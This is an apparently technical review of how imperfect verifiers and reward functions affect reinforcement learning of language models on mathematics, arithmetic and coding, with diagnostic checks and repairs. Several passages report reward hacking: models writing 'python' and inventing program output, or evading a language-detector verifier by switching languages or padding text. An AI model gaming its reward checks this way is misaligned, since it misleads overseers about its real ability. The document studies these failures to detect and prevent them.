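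The researchers have partly answered this criticism. In the October 2025 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues include the format reward as a comparison and state the gain beyond format in the abstract. The *Spurious Rewards* team reports that its results hold across several prompts, so one unlucky template can't explain them. The team also agrees with part of the criticism. It warns in the paper's 2026 abstract that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect a real improvement in ability, and in the conference version it recommends random and similar rewards as a control in future experiments.

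Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to GRPO's limit on each update, which can strengthen a model's existing habits even when the rewards carry no information. One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math is writing its working as program code, which it doesn't run. The model does better on mathematics when it writes code this way, and the share of outputs with such code rose from 65% to over 90% under random and similar rewards.

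Gupta and Joshi describe two rival explanations for the gains from random rewards. One is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pre-training. Given the first 60% of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other explanation is the strength of the starting model, because the effect of GRPO's limit seems too small to explain the gains and some models outside the Qwen family also improved. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a third view, that the gains come partly from flaws in the evaluation, since random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning when other researchers tried them.

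In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, the same random rewards helped the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only slightly. This fits the idea that a poor starting score explains part of the effect, because that version already handles the template well and has little format left to learn. But the result isn't conclusive, because the model may also have less to gain if its earlier training had already strengthened its useful behaviors.

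The random reward carried no information about correctness, but someone who looked only at the rising MATH-500 score might have concluded that the reward was teaching mathematics.

### What remains when both models face the same test

Hochlehnert and colleagues made part of the missing comparison for other models. They used the same software to evaluate starting models and trained models, chose suitable sampling settings and prompts for each model, and averaged the AIME scores over ten runs. The table gives four of their results, with the score before reinforcement learning first and the score after it second. R1-Distill-1.5B is a small model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

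| Starting model and trained model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, Open-RS3 | 84.9% → 84.2% | 28.7% → 29.7% | 22.3% → 24.7% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, DeepScaleR | 84.9% → 87.8% | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Oat-Zero-7B | 64.3% → 79.4% | 20.7% → 28.0% | 8.7% → 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero | 64.6% → 83.9% | 3.3% → 19.7% | 0.0% → 15.7% |

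The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement, so the original measurement was probably wrong. DeepScaleR started from the same model and did improve, so the Open-RS result can't be explained by a starting model that had nothing left to learn.

Oat-Zero-7B scored 15 points higher than its base model on MATH-500, even though the base model's score was itself 14 points higher than the one Liu and colleagues had measured with Qwen's template. A weak baseline therefore can't explain the whole gain. But Oat-Zero-7B did no better than the base model on AIME 2025, which has newer problems than the other two tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, meaning the training methods work better on familiar benchmarks than on new problems. The test may also have been too hard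 to show a modest improvement, since both models solved fewer than 3 of its 30 problems on average.

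## What happens when the training reward itself rejects correct answers?

The multiplication models could keep improving because their reward accepted a correct product even if the output continued after it. Suppose Tsilivis and colleagues had instead counted an output as correct, in both training and evaluation, only if the product was correct and the end-of-sequence token followed it. The two scores would then have agreed on every output, but a model that rarely stopped would have earned almost no reward and might never have got better at multiplication. In that case, a more tolerant evaluation afterwards would have found no hidden skill, because the strict reward would have blocked learning.

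### How little a strict reward can leave to learn from

If a model gives the correct answer in 95% of its outputs but ends only 1% of them properly, and the two are independent, a reward that requires both accepts $0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.95\%$ of outputs. About 96% of groups of four then contain no accepted output and produce no update, as in the earlier example of a verifier that accepts 1% of outputs. The table compares this reward with one that checks only the answer, and includes a less mature model that is correct 20% of the time.

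| Correct answers | Reward requires | Rollouts rewarded | Groups of four with no reward | Groups of four with both rewarded and unrewarded rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | answer | 95% | almost none | 19% |
| 95% | answer and ending | 0.95% | 96% | 4% |
| 20% | answer | 20% | 41% | 59% |
| 20% | answer and ending | 0.2% | 99% | 0.8% |

Only the groups in the last column change the model. With the answer-only reward, most of the 95% model's groups also produce no update, but this is because all four answers are correct and the model has little left to learn about multiplication. The 20% model still has most of the task to learn, and the strict reward cuts the share of its groups that produce an update from 59% to less than 1%.

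The average reward has the same problem. If $c$ is the chance of a correct answer and $e$ is the chance of a proper ending, the strict reward averages $c \times e$. With $e = 0.01$, raising accuracy from 20% to 30% raises the average strict reward by only 0.001, but raises the average answer-only reward by 0.1.

A model with a stopping rate of 1% can still learn, though. Larger groups are more likely to include one of the rare successes, and a single rewarded rollout has an advantage of 7.9 in a group of 64, compared with 1.73 in a group of four. Each rewarded rollout makes a proper ending more likely, so rewards become more frequent and learning can speed up. The model fails to learn if it never samples an ending, or if training finishes before the rare successes have changed its behavior enough.

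The calculation also assumes that rollouts for the same prompt succeed or fail independently. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures within groups of eight, although differences in prompt difficulty may explain part of it. In the extreme case, a model would end every output on 1% of prompts and none on the rest. Then 99% of groups would contain no reward, and in the other 1%, there would be no output that didn't end to compare with those that did.

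### Lenient or strict?

If a model rarely stops, rewarding only the answer therefore teaches it the task but not how to stop. The developer could instead reward only correct responses that also stop, which could teach both, but this gives almost no signal for either while the model rarely stops. The tradeoff is worst for an immature checkpoint, which still has to learn both.

Splitting the reward solves part of the problem. If a correct answer earns one point and a proper ending earns another, the model can learn to multiply even from outputs that never end. But stopping immediately without answering also earns one point, while answering correctly 20% of the time without stopping earns an average of 0.2. The model could therefore learn to stop before answering.

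It is safer to give the second point only when the answer is correct. If all four rollouts in a group are correct and one of them ends, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 2, which produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1. The model can still learn multiplication from a group in which no rollout ends, but the signal for ending stays as rare as before.

### When a required box made training collapse

Format requirements create the same dilemma. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to ten base models, using about 8,000 mathematics problems per run and eight rollouts per problem. Their usual reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no points for format. For comparison, they also gave −1 to any output that lacked the required format, such as a box around the final answer.

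Under the format penalty, Llama-3.1-8B quickly produced longer outputs without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format at first, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning got much shorter. With the usual reward, Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0% and Qwen's from 40.3% to 55.2%. (These gains aren't exact, because the researchers mostly used greedy decoding for the base models and sampling for the trained ones.)

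Zeng and colleagues explain that many base models can't follow the format at the start, so the penalty falls on many correct attempts. A small example shows how much harm this can do. Assume that boxed answers still earn 1 or 0, and that a group contains these four rollouts:

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, no box | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer, no box | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer, boxed | 0 | +1 |
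| Wrong answer, boxed | 0 | +1 |

The update makes the only correct answer less likely and two wrong answers more likely. The groups of four without any reward give the model no signal, but here it receives a strong signal about boxes that can outweigh the signal about mathematics.

The training curves alone wouldn't show that the reward was rejecting correct answers. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on their hardest problems with the usual reward, outputs also got much longer and accuracy didn't improve, but in that case the model produced few correct answers for the verifier to accept.

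Other projects had no such trouble with a required format. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared only the text between two answer tags with the reference answer, so a correct answer outside the tags earned a reward of 0. Even so, Qwen2.5 base models often used the tags from the start and soon did so reliably. The stricter format that Tang and colleagues tested, which required an end-of-sequence token, prevented runaway outputs.

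| Starting model | Required form | Reward without it | Rollouts per prompt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | format such as a box | −1 | 8 | Collapse |
| Qwen2.5-7B | format such as a box | −1 | 8 | Good compliance at first, later decline |
| Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | answer tags | 0 | 64 | Quick learning of the format and steady gains |
| Ling-2.5 base model, 104 billion weights | closed tags and end token | no credit | 16 | Proper endings |

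Llama most likely collapsed because it rarely met the requirement at first. Hu and colleagues also gave their models more help. They described the tags in the prompt, told the model to put its answer inside them, and ended the prompt with the opening tag for the reasoning. They sampled 64 rollouts per prompt, so even if well-formed answers were rare, a group had a good chance of containing one.

This can't explain the decline of Qwen2.5-7B, which complied early in both projects. One possible cause is the size of the penalty. An output that reached the length limit before giving a boxed answer would score −1, while a short, wrong boxed answer would score 0. That would make long reasoning risky, which fits the shorter outputs that Zeng and colleagues observed. But the two projects also used different algorithms, data and formats, and nobody has varied the penalty alone.

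### How often do verifiers reject correct answers?

Verifiers also reject correct answers that follow every instruction. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers reject 7 to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42 to 65% in general science, where answers contain more words. The rates below come from three verifiers in their survey.

| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
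|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model as verifier on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% |

Rules that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while language models used as graders mostly err by accepting wrong ones. AceMath-7B-RM is an exception, accepting 2.0% of wrong answers, but those answers were artificially corrupted and may be easier to recognise than a model's natural mistakes.

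Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, studied a widely used rule-based checker called Prime Verifier. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each problem in a large mathematics collection four times, and kept the 226,000 boxed answers that the checker rejected. Two larger language models then rechecked these answers, and both marked 87,000 of them (38.5%) as correct. The researchers read 200 of those and agreed that all but one were correct.

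The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct. The share of correct answers that were rejected can be much lower. Suppose a checker rejects 20 of 100 answers, and the 80 it accepts are all correct. If 38.5% of the rejected answers are correct, the checker has rejected 7.7 of 87.7 correct answers, or about 9%. Correct answers were most often rejected because they differed from the reference answer in language, formatting or notation. For example, the checker could reject "$k < -5$" when the reference answer was the interval $(-\infty, -5)$.

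Rejecting correct answers can leave a whole group of rollouts without reward. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen models on 5,000 hard problems with eight rollouts per problem. Early in training, the checker rejected all eight rollouts for 50% of the problems in a batch, while the language models used as judges rejected all eight for only 35%. So in about three of every ten groups that the checker rejected entirely, the judges accepted at least one answer.

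To measure the effect on training, they trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck every answer that Prime Verifier rejected. The table shows accuracy after training with each reward.

| Model and training reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
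| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

The average rose by 2.6 and 2.8 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, almost all of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that the researchers assembled because the answers are hard to verify. On the other three benchmarks together, the gain was only 0.2 points.

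The evaluation may have hidden some of the improvement. Xu and colleagues used a language model to grade HardVerify-Math but Prime Verifier to grade the other benchmarks. A model trained with TinyV could learn to give correct answers in forms that Prime Verifier rejects, which would lower its scores on those benchmarks. On the other hand, Prime Verifier was known to fail on the training problems, so correcting its errors would probably help less on an ordinary set of problems.

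### Random errors and systematic errors

The effect on training depends on the type of error as well as the error rate. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which depend only on whether the answer is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the question or the output, such as a missing box. A model can learn to avoid or trigger many systematic errors, but not random ones.

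For random errors, let $\rho^-$ be the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects and $\rho^+$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A correct answer earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^- - \rho^+.$$

$J$ is the fraction of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the fraction of wrong answers it accepts, so a perfect verifier has $J = 1$. If the verifier rejects 40% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, $J$ is 0.6, and correct answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, but by a smaller margin. At $J = 0$, both earn the same on average, and below zero, wrong answers earn more. Rad and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, predict slower learning when $J$ is between 0 and 1, no systematic learning at 0, and collapse below 0.

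Experiments partly support the theory. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, inverted the rewards for 40% of the training questions, which makes $J$ equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they inverted the rewards for only 30% of the questions, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts at most a delay.

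### What different errors do to the same task

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on arithmetic problems, where they always knew the correct answer. Their models added and subtracted three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A perfect verifier measured the models' true accuracy, but the models trained on deliberately corrupted versions of its verdicts. Each run had 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four rollouts per problem.

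The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems. A displayed formula is one that the model sets on its own line.

| Error in the training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without a displayed formula | 85.1% | 84.6% |
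| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Not all of the improvement came from new skill. The scores come from sampling at temperature 1, and lowering the temperature to 0.6 raised untrained Qwen's score from 20.6% to 53.3%. But all the trained models started from the same weights and were scored on the same test, so the differences between them still show the effect of the errors.

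Egashira and colleagues conclude that systematic false negatives only delay training, much as random errors do. The Qwen results support this, but OLMo finished nine points below its error-free run when the verifier required a displayed formula. More training might have closed the gap, but the learning rate was set to fall during the run, which left less room to catch up near the end.

In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every output that a language detector classified as English. At first this excluded nearly all correct answers, yet both models eventually learned the task. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repeated English words that caused the detector to misclassify its outputs. A strict reward for endings is similar in that training can succeed even when the verifier rejects almost every correct output, as long as the model sometimes produces one that it accepts.

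Egashira and colleagues note an exception when the verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of questions, because the model then gets no signal from that class and no change of style can help. Ordinary verifiers may do this on a smaller scale, since every correct rollout for a question fails when the reference answer is a phrase that no sensible answer would match character for character. This may be why Xu and colleagues found a lower final score, while Egashira and colleagues mostly found a delay.

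### Why accepting wrong answers can do more damage

If a verifier's only errors are false negatives, it rewards only correct answers, so a model can maximise its reward only by answering correctly in a form the verifier accepts. False positives let a model earn the full reward with wrong answers. If a verifier accepts any output that begins with "Certainly", a model that always begins that way earns 1 on every rollout, so the advantages are zero and training stops improving its arithmetic. The format penalty in *SimpleRL-Zoo* lies between these two cases, because a boxed wrong answer couldn't earn the full reward but still scored higher than an unboxed correct one.

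Rewarding "Certainly" did less harm than rewarding "python" because writing the word didn't interfere with the calculation, and the models usually still solved the problem. When the reward favoured "python", they wrote a program they couldn't run and made up its output. For the example above, one model gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues calculated the true advantage of each output, using the perfect verifier, and averaged it over the set $S_t$ of outputs that contain a trigger $t$:

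$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are more often correct than other outputs for the same problem. The researchers then ran about 60 training runs with OLMo, each of which rewarded a different three-word phrase. Four of them show the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Share of outputs before training | $C(t)$ | True reward after training |
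|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Common phrases with a negative value led to collapse. In the first run, the model repeated the prompt and never answered. The second phrase also appeared with wrong answers, but it was rarer, so the rewards for correct answers outweighed its effect and the phrase became less common. Phrases with a positive value spread and left the model with mediocre performance.

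A verifier with a lower error rate can even lead to a less accurate model. The researchers took the verifier that accepted answers close to the true value and restricted it to accept wrong answers only above that value, or only below it. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. The researchers suspect that the one-sided reward pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

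### Wrong programs that pass every time

These false positives were artificial, and each trigger worked on every problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors already present in MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks. MBPP checks each program with about three tests, so a wrong program can pass, and will pass every time the model writes it. An extended version adds about 105 tests per task.

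Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks with either the original tests or the further tests as the reward, using five random seeds for each. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the method and criteria before seeing the results. Zhang also used the further tests to grade both sets of models on tasks outside the training set.

After 400 steps, the models trained with the original tests had a training reward 8.37 points higher. On the new tasks, they scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. The extra reward brought no measurable gain in skill, but the false positives also did little measurable harm. Someone looking only at the training reward would have thought the original tests produced the better model.

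The share of rewarded programs that failed the further tests also stayed roughly constant, at about 15%. If the model had been learning to exploit the weak tests, this share should have grown. Zhang found that the untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output. The result plausibly differs from the arithmetic experiments because a wrong program that passes the tests for one task doesn't earn a reward on another, whereas "Certainly" earned a reward everywhere.

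Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the further tests, and confirmed errors in 48% of them. In many of the other cases, the further tests were wrong or used invalid inputs. Two other small models gave similar results, but none of the three had more than 1.5 billion weights, and a more capable model might find a general trick.

### Where the evidence still conflicts

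Some studies conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough, and others that noisy rewards are destructive. Gupta and Joshi attribute much of this disagreement to differences in the kind of error. Lv and colleagues inverted rewards at random, whereas Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced the reference answers with a model's own wrong answers, so the reward reinforced mistakes the model already tended to make. Replacing all the reference answers lowered the MATH-500 score by 9.0 points. The true effect of wrong references may be larger, because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct.

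Studies also disagree about whether random errors only slow training or leave the model permanently worse. The drift penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting point, may partly explain the disagreement. Random errors weaken the reward signal, so the reward and the penalty balance at a lower accuracy, and longer training can't make up the difference. In Rad and colleagues' theory, the model can recover fully without the penalty, although a run with a fixed budget may end before it does.

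Researchers also disagree about how to choose between two imperfect verifiers. Some recommend the one that accepts fewer wrong answers, others the one with the higher $J$. In a code-generation experiment with $J = 0.3$, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. This favours the stricter verifier when $J$ is equal, but the errors were random, so the result doesn't cover a verifier that always rejects the only format a model uses for its answers.

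## How can the disagreement be found and repaired?

A flat accuracy curve can mean that the model learned nothing, that the evaluation rejected its correct answers, or that the training reward did. If the developer has kept the model's outputs and both pieces of scoring code, five checks can usually separate these cases without any new training. From cheapest to most expensive, they are:

1. Plot output length and the share of truncated outputs beside reward and accuracy.
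2. Mark the same saved outputs with both the reward code and the evaluation code.
3. Check whether the rejected outputs begin with the correct answer.
4. Read a sample of the outputs on which the two codes disagree.
5. Run the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning through the same evaluation script.

The first check needs only the logs, and the next two need a short program. The fourth takes a person's time, and the fifth takes computing time because the old checkpoint has to generate new outputs.

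### What the curves can reveal

Four curves on one time axis narrow down the possible causes:

| Training reward | Evaluation accuracy | Outputs | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat | Many reach the limit | The evaluation may reject answers without an ending |
| Rises | Flat | Normal length | The two codes may extract or compare answers differently, or the reward may accept wrong answers |
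| Flat | Flat | Many reach the limit | The limit may cut off the answers, or the reward may require an ending |
| Flat | Flat | Normal length | The verifier may be unable to read the answers, or the task may be too hard |

The affected multiplication runs should have shown the first pattern, although Tsilivis and colleagues plotted only accuracy and length. When the reward is flat, Verma recommends checking, before changing the algorithm, whether the rollouts finish, whether the reward code finds an answer in them, and whether rewards differ within groups.

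The share of truncated outputs is more informative than the average length. If 90% of outputs have 59 tokens and 10% are cut off at a limit of 1,000, the average is 153 tokens, but a model that has started to reason at greater length could produce the same average. Training and evaluation often use different limits and decoding methods, so the truncated share needs to be plotted separately for each.

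### Marking the same outputs twice

The second check runs both scoring functions on the same saved outputs, so any difference in the scores must come from the functions. If they agree on every output but the reward and accuracy curves still diverge, the cause lies in how the outputs were generated, for example in the prompt or the decoding method. One symptom Verma lists is many format errors in evaluation and none in training, which points to two different prompt templates.

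This only works if the developer saved enough information about each rollout. Verma's list of what to log includes the full text, each component of the reward, whether the output was truncated, and the versions of the reward code and the answer parser. The log should also record whether the model produced an end-of-sequence token, because many programs delete that token when they convert an output to text.

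Suppose a developer marks 1,000 outputs from a trained multiplication model in this way. The numbers are invented.

| Verdicts | Outputs | What this suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 170 | The answers are correct and in the expected form | Both functions may accept the same wrong answers |
| Only the reward accepts | 780 | The model is right and the evaluation misses it | The reward may accept wrong answers |
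| Only the evaluation accepts | 5 | The reward misses a valid form | The evaluation may have picked out the right number by luck |
| Both reject | 45 | The answers are wrong | Both functions may miss the same correct form |

The reward function accepts 95.0% of the outputs and the evaluation accepts 17.5%. In 780 of the disagreements only the reward function accepts the output, and in 5 only the evaluation does. Occasional random errors in both functions can't explain such a lopsided split, so one function must apply a rule that the other doesn't.

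The counts can't show which function is right. A model that stops too rarely would produce this table. So would a model that lists one candidate after another, if the reward searches the whole output for the correct product. Even if both functions are right wherever they agree, true accuracy could be anywhere from 17.0% (if every disputed output is wrong) to 95.5% (if every one is correct).

The five outputs that only the evaluation accepts hardly affect the score, but they could matter for training. If they all answer the same type of question, the reward may reject every correct answer of that type, and the model would never learn from those answers.

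### Does the correct answer come first?

The third check is to test whether the extracted answer in each of the 825 outputs that the evaluation rejected begins with the reference answer, whatever follows. The Baidu researchers ran this kind of test on their model's puzzle answers. In the multiplication task, the program would compare the first eight digits after the marker with the correct product.

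If the test only checks whether an output begins with the reference answer, it can accept wrong answers. For example, an output of 120 would pass when the reference answer is 12. For answers without a fixed length, the program should also require that the next character isn't a digit. But in the multiplication task, that requirement would reject the outputs the test is meant to find if the model continues with more digits.

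Matches can also occur by chance. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that guesses will begin its answer with the right letter about a quarter of the time. A developer can estimate the rate of chance matches by repeating the test with the reference answers shuffled among the questions. For eight-digit products, shuffling should leave almost no matches, so a high match rate with the unshuffled references is strong evidence that the model can multiply.

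### Reading the disagreements

Suppose the developer now picks 50 of the 780 disputed outputs at random and reads them. If all 50 are correct, then with 95% confidence no more than about 6% of the 780 are wrong. That puts true accuracy at 90% or more, provided that the 170 outputs accepted by both functions are correct. If 20 of the 50 turn out to be wrong, the estimate is

$$0.17 + 0.78 \times 0.6 \approx 64\%,$$

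with a margin of about 11 percentage points either way. An hour of reading can therefore reduce a range of almost 80 points to a usable estimate. The other disagreements are few enough to read in full, and so are the 45 outputs that both functions reject.

The person reading the outputs should decide beforehand whether a correct product with extra digits counts as correct, and should not see which function accepted which output. Language models can read far more outputs than a person can, but different models tend to make the same mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that nine leading models used as judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. Unanimous agreement among models is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and a person should still check a few outputs.

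### What could the model do before?

The first four checks can show how accurate the trained model is, but not what it learned during reinforcement learning. If the reward function accepts 940 of 1,000 outputs from the starting checkpoint, the model could already multiply and training added about one point. If it accepts 480, training added about 47 points. Verma runs both checkpoints through one script because they have to be evaluated under the same protocol.

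When both checkpoints answer the same problems, the developer should also count how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Verma recommends a paired test such as McNemar's, which uses only these changes. A net gain of 20 problems out of 1,000 would rarely arise by chance if 30 answers changed to right and 10 to wrong, but it often would if the counts were 210 and 190.

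### Testing a verifier with rewritten answers

A developer can catch many errors before training by testing the verifier alone. Verma suggests starting with a few handmade cases: a good answer, a bad one and a near miss. For larger tests, the developer needs a way to get the right verdicts without paying people to mark thousands of answers.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (September 2026) tests verifiers by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break after a fraction. The rewritten answer is still correct, so a verifier that rejects it must be wrong. The audit applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 reference answers, about two-fifths of them synthetic, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers. It counted a rejection as an error only if that kind of answer was within the verifier's stated scope.

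The table gives the share of correct answers that each of three verifiers rejected. The first two are settings of the same program, Math-Verify. One looks for answers in LaTeX, the notation for typesetting mathematics, and the other for plain expressions. The third, from DeepSeek's mathematics work, tidies both answers and compares them as text. A dash marks rewrites that a verifier isn't meant to handle.

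| What the rewriting changed | Math-Verify, LaTeX | Math-Verify, plain | Text comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces, line breaks, punctuation | 37.2% | 50.0% | 4.4% |
| Markers around the mathematics | about 0% | 48.8% | 2.1% |
| Fractions and decimals | about 0% | 19.1% | 25.4% |
| Square roots | 0.2% | – | 35.1% |
| Sets | 37.5% | – | – |
| Bracket commands | 18.7% | – | about 0% |
| All rewrites it claims to handle | 20.1% | 46.2% | 4.8% |

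The totals depend on the mix of rewrites, and half of the rewritten answers differed only in spacing or punctuation. The text comparison has by far the best total, but without those answers it would reject about 5.3% and Math-Verify's LaTeX setting about 2.8%, reversing their order. The separate rows are therefore more useful than the totals to a developer whose code already trims spaces and full stops before calling the verifier. Real models don't produce these variants in the same proportions, and the audit involved no training, so its rates don't predict how much a model would lose.

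The fourth verifier tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then algebra. It crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the correct answers and accepted all the rest, so the way to repair it is to improve the parser rather than loosen the comparison.

The audit also tested wrong answers made by changing reference numbers by one. Three verifiers rejected all of them. The fourth rejected those below 10,000 and accepted the rest, because it tolerates a relative error of one part in ten thousand. For the product 10,280,655, it would accept any number within about 1,028, so a model could get the last three digits wrong and still receive the full reward.

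### Searching for wrong outputs that pass

Rewriting reference answers mainly finds false negatives. False positives are harder to find because an answer can be wrong in endless ways. Software testers handle a similar problem by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied fuzzing to verifiers for mathematics, tool calls and short programs.

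The method starts from tasks with known answers and produces outputs with typical faults, such as two contradictory final answers, or a program that prints the expected result instead of returning it. A loose verifier and a strict one grade every output. Outputs that only the loose verifier accepts may be exploitable, and the method can alter them to find more.

Ray's loose verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical outputs, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. Ray had put bugs in them deliberately, so these rates don't estimate how often verifiers in use make such errors. Ray then repaired the verifiers step by step. The loose mathematics verifier accepted the first number it found and passed 100 of 120 wrong outputs. When Ray required a marker before the final answer, only 28 passed. Adding a check for contradictory answers changed nothing, and a tighter numerical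 comparison then rejected the remaining 28. The contradiction check might have caught many errors if Ray had added it first.

A simple search for high-scoring outputs then exploited the bug in the loose mathematics verifier. The average reward reached 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 15% of the same outputs. The search chose among prepared templates and didn't train a language model, so it shows that the bug is easy to find but not how quickly a real model would find it.

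Ray also tested existing programs. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct outputs and 10 of 60 that Ray had labelled wrong. In all 10, the right value appeared in a sentence but not in the form of a final answer, so whether Math-Verify made a mistake depends on whether the task requires that form. A JSON validator, which checks whether structured data has the required fields, accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it failed to parse any of them. A fuzzing report should therefore count unreadable outputs separately. It should also include correct outputs, because a verifier that rejects everything has no false positives.

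A clean result before training can also become outdated, because the model may start to produce outputs in forms that nobody tested. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also describe a way to track false negatives during a run with little compute, by having a small second verifier recheck about 10% of the rejected outputs.

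### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on where the error is:

| Repair | What it fixes | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared grading function | Different verdicts on the same output | Little code; saved outputs can be marked again | Both scores may share one error |
| Stopping rule at evaluation | Correct answers rejected for what follows them | A new evaluation at most | The model still doesn't stop by itself |
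| Reward that includes a proper ending | The model's failure to stop | A new training run | Almost no signal if endings are rare |
| Brief supervised training on format | Missing endings, tags or boxes | Examples and a short extra run | The starting checkpoint is no longer the same |
| Separate scores for answer and format | Confusion about what failed | Logging and reporting more numbers | A model may collect format points without solving the task |

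The first two repairs are enough if only the evaluation was wrong, but not if the reward rejected correct answers.

### Why a shared function isn't enough

Using one function for both scores guarantees that they agree on every output, even if the developer keeps the worse function. In the invented example, both scores would be 95.0% with the reward function or 17.5% with the evaluation function. Keeping the faulty evaluation function would do lasting damage, because the next training run would reward only the outputs it accepts.

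Using the same function for reward and evaluation also hides grading errors. If only the reward accepts small numerical errors, the gap between the reward and accuracy curves shows that something is wrong. With a shared function that accepts them, both curves rise while the model writes products with three wrong digits, and no check that compares the reward with the evaluation would find this.

It is safer to share the function for everyday use and run a second, independent check on a small sample, such as 200 outputs that a person has marked. Gupta and Joshi similarly recommend that researchers report a more trustworthy reward beside the one used in training and describe the evaluation grader separately.

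Teams need to share the settings as well as the code. In the audit of rewritten answers, the two settings of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the correct answers. Two teams could both truthfully report using Math-Verify and still grade roughly half of such answers differently.

### Repairing the model itself

A stopping rule changes the score but not the model, so anyone who uses the model later needs the same rule. The alternatives are to reward the model for ending its answers properly or to train it on examples that do.

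A reward for endings works only if the model already produces some, and the treatment of truncated rollouts affects how much it learns from them. Brief supervised training doesn't require the model to produce endings first. Verma describes a warm-up on a few hundred worked solutions that took 313 steps and raised the share of correctly predicted tokens from 75.4% to 93.3%. A model can score well on this measure and still fail when it has to continue from its own text, so Verma also checks freely generated outputs. To teach endings, the loss has to include the end-of-sequence token.

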